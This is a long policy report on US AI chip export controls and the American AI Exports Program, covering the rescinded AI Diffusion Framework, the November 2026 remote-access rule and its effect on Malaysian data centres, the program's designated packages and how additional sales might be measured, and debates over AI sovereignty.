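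A data centre operator could also avoid the country cap by becoming what BIS called a validated end user, which meant accepting strict security requirements covering cybersecurity, supply chains, staff and ownership. An operator from a close ally could get a single authorisation for data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. But it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

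An operator from a capped country had its own chip allowance in each country where it won authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set these allowances to keep the operator's clusters about 12 months behind the world's largest. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that trusted operators' chips did not count towards the country cap. Malaysia could therefore have had many more than 50,000 H100s if most of them belonged to companies the US government had vetted.

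### The arguments for keeping it and for repealing it

According to the framework's preamble, Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required, and a worldwide requirement would let BIS see who was buying and where. BIS also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters spread. It accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless reliable foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, so it included the exemptions and the trusted-operator scheme.

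When BIS announced the repeal on 13 May 2025, it argued that the framework would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS promised to replace the framework with a "bold, inclusive strategy" on American AI.

The diplomatic argument is the most convincing of the three. The framework put Poland, a NATO member, in the same group as countries that have no alliance with the United States. The single cap also made little sense for countries of very different sizes. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *The Parting Blow* that India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

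The argument that the framework would have hurt American innovation is weaker, because the framework did not limit how many chips an American company could use at home. However, it capped the share of their computing power that American cloud companies could place abroad, and some companies might have lost foreign sales that help pay for research.

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS raised a different objection, as it expected capped countries to drift gradually away from American technology. They would also have had a reason to favour open-weight models, which the framework did not control, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were already offering good ones. The exports programme responds to much the same worry by trying to make the American offer more attractive. It is impossible to know whether the framework would have pushed countries away, because it never came into operation.

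### Announced in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

BIS announced the repeal two days before companies had to start complying. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, told BIS staff not to enforce the framework and promised a formal notice later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) pointed out that BIS had only started the repeal, and that it intended to issue a replacement but had not said when it would come or what it would contain.

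The formal notice took 18 months, so the framework was still in the federal regulations when Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. BIS removed most of it through the interim final rule it published on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it.

Some parts of the framework had written earlier BIS guidance into law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the delay left companies unsure whether those parts still applied. Two pieces have survived the repeal, an exception for companies that make or develop chips and a rule that extends US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

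### The draft replacement

The Commerce Department drafted a replacement. On 26 February 2026, six days after the New Delhi announcement, a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on a government website as pending review by other agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. In that respect it resembled the framework it was meant to replace. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the department had promised something "much simpler" in spring 2025 and that, in drafting the rule, it had also considered requiring investments.

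Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. In a longer version of the Reuters report, Freifeld (2026) quoted a US official saying it "was always a draft and remains a draft". On 16 March, Commerce announced the call for full-stack packages.

An analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, treats the withdrawn rule and the exports programme as "two distinct but parallel" initiatives. The timing fits that view, because officials drafted new limits seven months after Trump created the programme. They would have had no reason to do so if they had thought the programme made limits unnecessary.

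### What limited sales in the meantime

The controls that BIS had built up since October 2022 continued to limit sales. They required a licence to send advanced chips to China. From October 2023, they also required one for a longer list of destinations and for any company headquartered in an embargoed country, wherever it operated. The list included several Gulf states, so HUMAIN and G42 needed Commerce's approval for their Nvidia chips, and Washington could negotiate a chip agreement with Qatar. Malaysia was not on the list.

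BIS issued three pieces of guidance when it announced the repeal, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). They covered the use of American chips to train AI models, ways to keep chips from being diverted, and the risks of dealing in China's own advanced chips. Much of this guidance relied on catch-all controls, under which an ordinary sale needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer intends a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) concluded that companies now had more checking to do but could work with more countries. Under the framework, officials would have reviewed large orders. The government was now relying on sellers to notice suspicious customers instead.

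The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published exactly a year after the framework, loosened one part of US policy towards China by letting officials consider applications to sell some chips there case by case. Officials would still normally refuse applications to sell to Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that could not import an H100 could therefore use thousands of them in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the data centre's owner generally needed no licence to provide access.

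### The November rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 has two main parts, one about who uses the chips and the other about where they go.

The part about users applies to data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That is equivalent to 758 H100s or about 330 B200s. BIS decides these applications case by case.

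A data centre owner needs its own licence if it takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Owners that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays.

The part about destinations is the licence requirement mentioned earlier for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which also covers transfers within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the secretary of commerce can add other countries. American-headquartered companies are exempt, as are foreign companies whose ultimate parent is American. In return, the government gets monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

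The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on some foreign designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The BIS press release describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", provided that nobody uses it to threaten national security.

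A scandal may have influenced the timing of the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that Megaspeed bought $12 billion of AI chips from Nvidia, some of which may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. But Wiley describes the rule as "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages of regulation in a week, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

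### One data centre under three sets of rules

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor wants 4,000 H100s to serve local hospitals and banks. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the order comes to about 63.3 million TPP.

If BIS had enforced the framework, the exporter would have needed a licence, because the order was more than twice the small-order limit. To get one, it would have had to send BIS a firm purchase order. Approval would have been likely as long as Malaysia was still under its cap, of which the order would have used about 8 percent. The company could have avoided the licence by spreading its purchases over three calendar years, with 1,699 chips in each of the first two and 602 in the third. If it planned to grow much larger, it could have applied for trusted-operator status.

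Between May 2025 and November 2026, the exporter needed no licence. It had to check that the buyer was not Chinese-owned and watch for signs that the chips would go elsewhere, but there was no limit on how many chips a country could receive. Once the chips were running, the company could rent some of them to a Chinese customer.

Since 19 November 2026, the exporter has needed a licence for all 4,000 chips. A Malaysian university that wants 100 H100s for its own data centre now appears to need one too. The framework had a licence exception for small orders, but Morrison Foerster names only the manufacturing exception as surviving.

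| | Framework, if enforced | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for 4,000 H100s | Yes, with approval likely under the cap | No | Yes |
| Licence for 100 H100s | No | No | Apparently yes |
| Cap for Malaysia | About 49,900 H100s, not counting trusted operators | None | None |
| Licence if an American-owned company in Malaysia orders 4,000 | Yes, unless it is a trusted operator | No | No, but monthly reports |
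| Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Possible, subject to any conditions in the licence | Generally allowed | Needs a licence |

The company also faces a limit if it rents to Chinese customers. It can supply them with up to 757 H100s in total before it passes the threshold. Opening another site may not help, because BIS counts linked data centres together. If the company supplied Chinese customers with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total would be 800 and it would need a licence. A Chinese online shop that used the chips only to recommend products would not count.

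In its hospital and bank business, the company's main disadvantage is that a competing American cloud company nearby can order the same 4,000 chips without waiting for a BIS licence. If the Malaysian company belongs to a designated package, its supplier may get priority in the licence queue but still has to wait.

### Reactions in Malaysia and in the industry

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Investors reacted immediately, and shares in MN Holdings, one of the companies affected, fell by as much as 19.35 percent during the day on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

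Malaysia's government accepted that data centres would have to comply, but the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he would notify all of them once the United States had officially communicated the rules. A day later, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) included a call for guidance and support for the affected companies.

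On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules properly because it lacked records of who was importing the chips. He asked the United States for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The framework was meant to fill a similar gap. Most exporters had not needed a licence for Malaysia, so BIS had no applications to compile a full list of buyers from.

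The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. His objection concerns more than Chinese investors. Under the framework, a Japanese or French operator could have won trusted status and built data centres in Malaysia under a single authorisation, but under the November rule its suppliers need a licence for Malaysia, just as a local company's do.

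The law firm Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators, chip designers and others to consider commenting before the deadline of 19 January 2027, especially on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also objected to BIS's assertions about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal, calling them "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice might now have to defend deals it had thought were lawful.

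### Did promotion replace the framework?

The exports programme took over very little of what the framework would have done. It is voluntary, so a company that wants to sell chips abroad need not take part. Designated packages must still comply with export controls, so the programme does not replace those controls.

The export programme partly replaced the framework's incentives. Under the framework, governments could earn a higher cap on chips by promising to protect them, and operators could earn larger allowances by improving their security. The programme instead offers diplomatic help and possible finance to buyers who choose American technology. Consortia have to describe their security measures, so the US government still has some influence over how buyers protect the equipment, but only in deals that go through the programme.

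The US now limits chip exports through export licences. In the Gulf, officials set quantities deal by deal, as they did with the 35,000-chip approvals for HUMAIN and G42. Elsewhere, the November rule brought back part of what the framework was meant to do, although the Trump administration had rejected the framework's worldwide system. All five countries named in the rule were capped under the framework. The Trump administration singled them out citing the risk of diversion, which the Biden administration had also given as a reason for the framework.

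The effect on buyers varies by country. Poland and Kenya, for example, are better off than they would have been under the framework, because they have no cap and their companies can generally buy chips without a licence. Malaysian companies also avoid the cap, but they lost the small-order exemption and the published figures for how much they could expect to buy.

The November rule may even help the programme make sales in the five named countries. A Malaysian health ministry that wants to run its transcription system in a locally owned data centre may have to wait for a licence before the chips can arrive, but it can start sooner if it rents from an American-owned one.

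## What has been selected and sold, and would it have sold anyway?

By early December 2026, the American AI Exports Program had received 78 applications, and the Commerce Department had designated 33 packages. No company or official appears to have announced a sale made through the programme, but this is weak evidence about demand because the packages had been on the official menu for less than three weeks. Even a large sale would not show that the programme caused it. Every anchor member had to affirm that it already had experience selling abroad, so a buyer might have chosen the same product without Washington's help.

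### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies had until 30 June to apply. Two weeks later David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a House hearing that 78 applications was "probably three times" what officials had estimated, the news agency IANS (2026) reported. Commerce must therefore have expected about 26 applications, fewer than the number of packages it eventually designated.

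The response was a relief after a slow start. In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) had described delays and some confusion in the rollout. But the number of applications only measures how much companies want official backing, because a pre-set consortium did not need a buyer and the same company could lead several applications.

The 33 packages that Commerce announced on 16 November amount to 42 percent of the applications. The final acceptance rate may be higher, because Stan calls these the first group and some of the other 45 may still be under review. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* lists some reasons a proposal might fail, such as the consortium being unable to affirm that it meets the ownership rules, or someone associated with a member being under criminal investigation over export controls.

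Commerce planned to review proposals as they arrived, so early applicants may have waited even further past its 60-day target than those who filed on the last day. The table compares the two, assuming the completeness check took the full 14 business days and Commerce asked for no clarification.

| | Filed 1 April | Filed 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check ends | 21 April | 21 July |
| Target date for a decision | 20 June | 19 September |
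| Public announcement | 16 November | 16 November |
| Days from filing to announcement | 229 | 139 |
| Days from target to announcement | 149 | 58 |

On these assumptions Commerce missed its target by two to five months. The delay may have been shorter, because the 60 days start only when a proposal is complete, so an applicant that took weeks to answer a question delayed its own decision. Commerce may also have told some companies privately before it published the list. But a decision on 16 November would have met the target only if Commerce had judged the proposal complete on or after 17 September, 11 weeks after the application period closed. That could easily have happened with a few complicated proposals, but it is less likely for all 33. Three times the expected workload is a simpler explanation for much of the delay.

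### Who leads the packages

The 33 packages have only 19 anchor members, according to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026), which names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. AMD leads 11 packages, a third of the total. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI lead one each. The other 14 anchors lead the remaining 18 packages, so at most four of them lead more than one.

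AMD's 11 packages don't mean that it will sell more than Nvidia, because a company can gather all its partners into one consortium or build a separate package around each group. Nvidia brought more than 50 companies into a single alliance. The rules on foreign companies may have encouraged AMD to split its partners up. A national champion can take a leading role only in a package for its own country, so a supplier that works with several national champions would need several packages.

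AMD may also have more to gain than Nvidia from an introduction by an American diplomat. Nvidia dominates the market for AI accelerators, and many buyers would approach it anyway. Being included in the offer gives AMD a chance to be considered. But if a foreign ministry then buys AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's, the sale replaces one American export with another rather than adding to the total.

The packages also overlap. OpenAI has its own and takes part in another that AMD leads, so a customer can find OpenAI's models in at least two packages. The number of packages is therefore a poor guide to the number of different products on offer. An alliance of more than 50 companies also counts as one package, although it probably works more like a catalogue from which a customer and Nvidia would put together a particular system.

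Salesforce's package, built around its platform for AI agents, is closer to a finished product. Kendall Collins, who runs Missionforce, the company's government cloud business, leads the bid.

A health ministry might use such a package to handle hospital appointments. When a patient writes to ask for a later date, the agent would find the appointment in the hospital's records, check which times are free, have a model draft a reply, and change the booking when the patient agrees. The package's data software, from Informatica, would help the ministry decide which records the agent may read.

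### What "full-stack" means when the customer rents

The ministry in this example would get user accounts and a regular bill but no chips, and Salesforce would look after the machines. The service includes all five layers because it could not run without them, but so does almost any AI service that a company hosts for its customers. The ministry could have bought much the same service before the programme existed, when nobody would have called it a full-stack export.

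The programme's rules allow this. Cloud services count as hardware, and the International Trade Administration does not ask consortia to hand over any equipment. This is sensible for buyers who want working software and have no use for a data centre, but it means that "full-stack" covers both exports of equipment and exports of cloud services, which are very different.

| | Hosted service | Data centre in the buyer's country |
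|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Access to software over the internet | Chips, servers and the software that runs on them |
| Typical payment | Regular fees | A large purchase, often with a loan |
| Export licence for chips | Usually no new one, if the provider's machines are already in place | May be necessary, depending on the country and owner |
| Ending the arrangement | The buyer can leave when the contract ends | The equipment and any debt remain |

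Priority for export licences does little to help a company that serves foreign customers from data centres it already has. Priority for loans may not help much either, because a ministry can often pay a monthly fee from its ordinary budget. A hosted service would benefit mainly from help in meeting officials and winning their confidence. Salesforce already has some of those contacts and some of that confidence, as it says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries.

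Hosted services may also do less for the administration's long-term aims. A country that has installed thousands of American accelerators will probably keep using them for years. A ministry that rents an appointment system can switch to another when the contract ends, though it would have to move its data and retrain staff. But a hosted service is much easier to sell, and a package that starts with a few hundred accounts could be running in several countries before the first data centre has its power supply.

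### What would count as a sale?

The American government does not sell the packages itself. The Department of Commerce says its representatives are "available to facilitate deals" between foreign buyers and the designated consortia. For example, an embassy official might show the menu to a health ministry and arrange a meeting with two anchors. The ministry would then negotiate and sign a contract with the companies, which might keep it confidential. After the negotiations, the government might help with a licence or refer the ministry to a lender.

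Some early sales could therefore go unnoticed. Officials could also count too many, because the April call for proposals does not define a sale made through the programme. A strict definition would cover only designated packages bought after officials had helped, while a loose one might cover any foreign sale by a consortium member. With members such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the loose definition could count billions of dollars in sales to customers who had never heard of the programme.

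The choice also affects the Peace Corps, which plans to send its technical volunteers only to countries that have bought AI through the programme. The agency will need to know which purchases qualify.

The first announced sale may come from the on-demand round, because its applicants must already have a specific deal in mind. A company could apply in December for a deal it had been negotiating all year and sign the contract soon after Commerce approved it.

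### The chip agreement with Qatar

A much larger agreement came a week after the designations. On 23 November, Commerce announced that it would authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Commerce put the value at "tens of billions of dollars".

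The agreement also includes security requirements covering physical access to the chips, remote access to the computing power, and checks on who the customers are. BIS will monitor compliance.

The Qatar deal is an agreement between governments about what Commerce will permit, not a sale through the exports programme. In its announcement, Commerce did not name a seller or a designated package, and it mentioned only chips, not the other four layers. The figures are also upper limits, so QAI could buy fewer than the 100,000 chips the agreement authorises.

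The government's role in Qatar also differs from its role in the exports programme, which is supposed to win over customers who are free to choose something else. Qatar's companies already wanted the chips but needed a licence, which only the United States could grant. By agreeing to grant it, Commerce made possible sales that its own rules would otherwise have blocked.

The programme and the Qatar agreement could still overlap. A designated consortium might sell a package to Qatari hospitals and run it in an American-operated data centre in Doha, using some of the 200,000 chips. If Commerce then reported those chips both under the Qatar agreement and as a programme sale, it would count the same exports twice.

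### Statecraft or a stamp of approval?

While companies were still preparing their applications, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil criticised the programme in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026). They argued that the administration must treat it as economic statecraft, the use of economic tools such as loans and licences to achieve foreign policy goals, and not as "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway".

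Suppose two health ministries are interested in the hospital transcription system described earlier. The first has used an American cloud company for ten years and wants to add transcription to its existing contract. The second considers its American and Chinese bids about equally good and needs a loan to pay for either. An official with time for only one is more likely to get a signed contract by choosing the first, but the second is where the official's work could change the result.

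Economists call this difference additionality. A programme's additional sales are those that would not have happened without it. The first ministry's contract is not additional, even if the ambassador attends the signing. The second ministry's is additional if the American bid wins because of a visit or loan that the programme arranged.

Officials have an incentive to prefer the first ministry. They can report the sale as a success, and nobody can easily prove that it would have happened anyway. If they spend six months on the second ministry and it chooses the Chinese bid, they have nothing to report. If officials judge the programme by the total value of its deals, they will therefore tend to favour customers who need no persuading.

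Commerce prefers markets where officials could sway the buyer, which comes close to testing whether a sale would have happened without their help. But Commerce also prefers markets with demonstrated demand, and the two preferences can conflict. If customers are already asking for an American product, the applicant will find it harder to show that official help would matter.

Commerce also applied the test before consortia needed to have a customer. An anchor could argue that officials could influence ministries in, say, Southeast Asia, and Commerce could find that plausible, but whether the help made a difference depends on the particular ministry, which would be identified only later. The on-demand round suits the test better because Commerce can look at an actual deal and ask what is holding it up. However, that round also carries the greatest risk of approving a deal that is nearly finished.

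### The case for helping anyway

The administration gives several reasons for the programme, and some depend more than others on whether the exports would have happened anyway. When Commerce opened the call, William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, told companies the aims were more exports, well-paid American jobs and a world that builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, according to the department. Fogel was blunter at the July hearing, saying of competition with China, "This is a race America has to win."

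The jobs argument and the race argument both depend on sales that would not have happened without the program. If an American company would have won a contract anyway, that contract adds no jobs and takes no customer away from China. On both aims, Winter-Levy and Tawil are judging the administration by its own goals.

Bill Huizenga, who chairs a House subcommittee that oversees both export promotion and export controls, gave a different reason at the same hearing. He said the programme would promote American AI "by making it as easy as possible" for partners to build with it securely (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). He also said he had supported writing it into law.

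That argument can justify some help even for deals that would happen anyway. Without the programme, a ministry might still have bought American technology, but taken another year to find five suitable suppliers and check that their products work together, or settled for weaker security. If the programme saves the ministry that year, or if a consortium adds protection for patient records in order to qualify, the programme has done some good without adding a sale. These benefits are probably smaller for a hosted service like Salesforce's, whose supplier had already put the parts together.

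This disagreement reflects an older one about export promotion. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service* (2026) reports that supporters say it creates jobs and counters China's influence, while sceptics see it as subsidies that distort markets and favour companies with political connections. The exports programme offers some evidence for both views. It is open to small companies and has no limit on the number of packages, which makes favouritism less of a concern. But the secretary of commerce has wide discretion, and several of the companies he chose are among the largest in the world.

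### How to measure the difference

Nobody can observe the same tender both with and without American help, so the usual solution is to compare similar cases. In an invented example, designated consortia bid for 40 hospital contracts worth $50 million each over two years and win 24. Similar American consortia without a designation bid for 40 similar contracts and win 20.

Commerce could truthfully announce $1.2 billion of sales from 24 contracts. But the comparison suggests that the consortia would have won about 20 of them without help, so the program added only four, worth $200 million. If another American company would have won one of those four, the United States gained only three, worth $150 million, or an eighth of the announced total. Officials would then have to weigh the cost of the staff and any loan losses against the benefit of those three contracts, not all 24.

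It is hard to find cases similar enough to compare. Commerce could compare the designated packages with the applications it rejected, but it presumably rejected the weaker ones, which would have won fewer contracts anyway. It also does not score proposals, so researchers cannot compare nearly identical packages just above and below a cutoff. If Commerce designates more packages next year, a better test might be whether those companies start to win more often after designation than similar companies that are still waiting.

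Commerce would have to collect the information from the beginning, because companies and ministries will not remember it accurately in three years' time.

| Information | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every bid by a designated consortium, including those it lost | How often designated packages win |
| Similar bids by American companies outside the programme | How often they would win without help |
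| The other bidders and their countries | Whether the programme took business from China or from another American company |
| The state of negotiations when officials first became involved | Whether the buyer had already decided |
| The help each consortium received, with dates | Whether an introduction, a loan or a faster licence made the difference |
| The buyer's own account of its choice | Whether the help mattered to the person who decided |

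Since the November chip rule, some foreign-owned data centres in five countries have needed a licence that they did not need before. If designation gets one of them its chips three months sooner, the programme has removed part of a delay that another office in the same department created. The company benefits, but it is no better off than it was in October.

The government's current published figures fall far short of this. Commerce reported $428 billion of "client-verified" deals in 2025, and the State Department said it had contributed to more than $515 billion of commercial gains since January 2025, IANS reported. A client can confirm that a deal took place and that officials helped, but would find it much harder to know what would have happened without them. A company that expects to need the same officials again also has little reason to play down their part. The two departments work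 on some deals together, so adding their totals could count those deals twice.

Aircraft sales show how uncertain such claims can be. The Congressional Research Service reports that Commerce has highlighted its export officials' role in securing a $30 billion sale of Boeing aircraft to Turkish Airlines. Their help may have decided the sale. The airline may equally have preferred Boeing's aircraft, price or delivery dates, and would have ordered without their help. The sale would be worth $30 billion in either case, so its value can't show whether the officials made a difference.

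The way Commerce chooses its examples is also a reason for caution. In 2023 its inspector general examined the International Trade Administration's work on foreign trade barriers and found that the agency had picked "the most compelling" stories for Congress and the public, which gave an impression of success in cases it had not fully resolved. The Congressional Research Service had trouble finding basic information about the agency, such as how it divides its staff.

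Until better data exist, the membership of the first 33 consortia gives a rough idea of where additional sales are likely. A company such as Microsoft already has offices, partners and government customers in many countries, so an embassy will seldom introduce it to a buyer it couldn't have reached itself. A small company with a good product for farmers or clinics may know nobody in a foreign ministry. Congress has already told Commerce's export promotion service to concentrate on small and medium-sized companies. The programme would probably produce more additional sales if officials did the same with the menu, even though the total would look less impressive.

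### Too few people to sell it

The Foreign Commercial Service, the part of the International Trade Administration that helps American companies in foreign markets, is mainly responsible for presenting the menu abroad. It has about 200 personnel, according to IANS, and staff at missions in around 80 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would be an average of two or three people per country. They also promote other American exports, and at the July hearing Huizenga mentioned Michigan's office furniture and blueberries in the same remarks as AI.

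An official in one of these offices now has 33 packages to learn, including 11 from AMD. To help a health ministry, the official would need to know which packages include a good transcription tool, which can run on a hospital's existing machines, and which need a licence. Companies can supply some of this information, but each will recommend its own package.

The staff had been shrinking before the programme began. Global Markets, the unit that contains the service, went from the equivalent of 888 full-time employees in fiscal 2023 to 678 in 2024. The administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut that to 313 and reduced the unit's funding from $372.5 million in 2024 to $178.3 million.

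The diplomats' professional association, AFSA (2025), warned the Senate that losing $50 million in emergency funding was already causing harm. Foreign Service officers and their families had received orders to stay where they were for another year. According to a bill in the U.S. Congress, the proposed cut would remove 39 percent of the unit's staff and leave it at its smallest in more than two decades. That percentage was probably calculated from a later, already smaller workforce.

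Congress gave the International Trade Administration $562 million for 2026, more than the $420 million the administration had requested. For 2027, the administration again asked for $420 million, and for 1,091 employees across the agency, down from 1,297. It made that request the same spring it opened a programme that drew three times as many applications as it had planned for.

The shortage came up twice in the House in 2026. Govly's *Helping American Businesses Win Abroad* (2026) lists underfunding and understaffing among the problems that members and witnesses discussed in April. At the July hearing, lawmakers worried about whether Commerce and State had enough people and a clear enough division of work. Govly's *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also mentions falling staff numbers at Commerce. Fogel replied that his service was present at only about a third of American diplomatic posts,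 but that its offices covered about 95 percent of world economic output.

That coverage is good for selling to large economies. Commerce generally lacks posts in smaller ones, where State Department economic officers do the work instead. About 60 embassies have a formal arrangement with Commerce for this. The officers may know the country's ministers well, but most have less business experience than their Commerce colleagues. Participants at the July hearing discussed giving them more training.

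Many of the developing countries that Kratsios addressed in New Delhi belong to this group. American technology companies are less likely to have their own sales staff there, so an introduction from the embassy could help more than it would in Tokyo or Berlin. To win customers whom American companies would not have reached by themselves, the programme may have to find a good share of them in places where the Foreign Commercial Service has no office.

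## Does buying the American stack make a country sovereign in AI?

Buying American AI can give a country working systems quickly. If the country buys machines rather than subscriptions, it can also keep the equipment. But it does not gain control over the next generation of chips or the best closed models, which American companies sell and the US government can restrict.

Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, a newsletter essay by someone who attended the summit, counts about 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries outside the United States and China, up from about 50 in 2024. Many of these projects aim to reduce reliance on foreign technology, including American technology. So in New Delhi, Kratsios was offering the American stack as a route to sovereignty to governments that partly wanted to rely less on it.

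### What Kratsios means by sovereignty

Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that the stack is too complex for any country to make alone, and that a country that waits until it can will fall behind. In his view, it should buy the best components now while its own companies develop theirs. He called the goal "strategic autonomy" and contrasted it with self-sufficiency.

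He also promised that American companies would build infrastructure inside the buyer's country and that the buyer would own it ("it's yours"). In an interview for Fox News, he told Tanvi Ratna that it "belongs to the country deploying it". Sensitive data would stay within the country's borders, and local developers could adapt American open models to their own languages.

His argument about self-sufficiency is strong. The World Bank expects the largest American cloud companies to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, which is more than Argentina's economy produces in a year. The machines that make the most advanced chips cost at least $220 million each, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Even the United States depends on ASML and on factories in Taiwan.

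The promise about ownership is weaker. Consensus Drift calls it "ownership-with-conditions", because Washington keeps influence over upgrades, replacement parts, access to frontier models and future security requirements. It also says the American companies the programme relies on mostly earn their money from managed services, not from handing over infrastructure. The Salesforce package that Commerce designated in November follows this model, since the customer rents everything.

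### Should AI have global rules?

Kratsios tied sovereignty to his rejection of global governance. He argued that AI rules should reflect the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He said international bodies focus on speculative risks, and that the resulting rules slow adoption, protect established companies and shut out developing countries. He warned that fear could hold back AI as, he said, it had held back nuclear power for decades.

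The United States nevertheless signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, Russia and the European Union, after refusing to sign the statement from the previous summit in Paris. The new declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept that kind of cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

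The World Bank partly agrees with Kratsios. It advises developing countries to begin with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, and to avoid rules that create needless barriers. But it thinks small countries can get better terms by acting together. Its model is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which pools the demand of many poorer countries so that manufacturers take them seriously. Several health ministries could likewise commit to buying only transcription systems that let them take their records elsewhere, and a supplier might find that harder to ignore than the same demand from one ministry.

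A country that buys an American package accepts some American rules even if it avoids global ones, because exported packages have to meet American-approved security standards, though the country can at least choose whether to buy.

### Who can cut off each layer?

A country's dependence varies by layer. The table lists closed and open-weight models separately because that difference matters more here than the developer's nationality. It omits security, which applies across the other layers.

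| Layer | Who could cut it off | Whose law reaches the data | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government or the maker can stop new supplies, but installed chips keep working | The host country's, if a local organisation runs the machines | High: new equipment and adapted software |
| Cloud | The provider or its home government, possibly at short notice | The host country's and often the provider's home country's | Moderate to high: data and connections have to move |
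| Closed model | The developer or its home government | Depends on who hosts the model | Moderate: the buyer has to test and adjust a replacement |
| Open-weight model | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but new versions may stop | Depends on who hosts the model | Lower: the buyer keeps the old model while testing another |
| Application | The vendor, if it hosts the software or controls the licence | Often the vendor's home country's, if the vendor holds the data | High if records and corrections stay with the vendor |

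Recent changes in US policy show how little control buyers have over chips, the first layer of the stack. Washington's rule changes spared India a cap on its chip imports and required locally owned companies in Malaysia to obtain licences.

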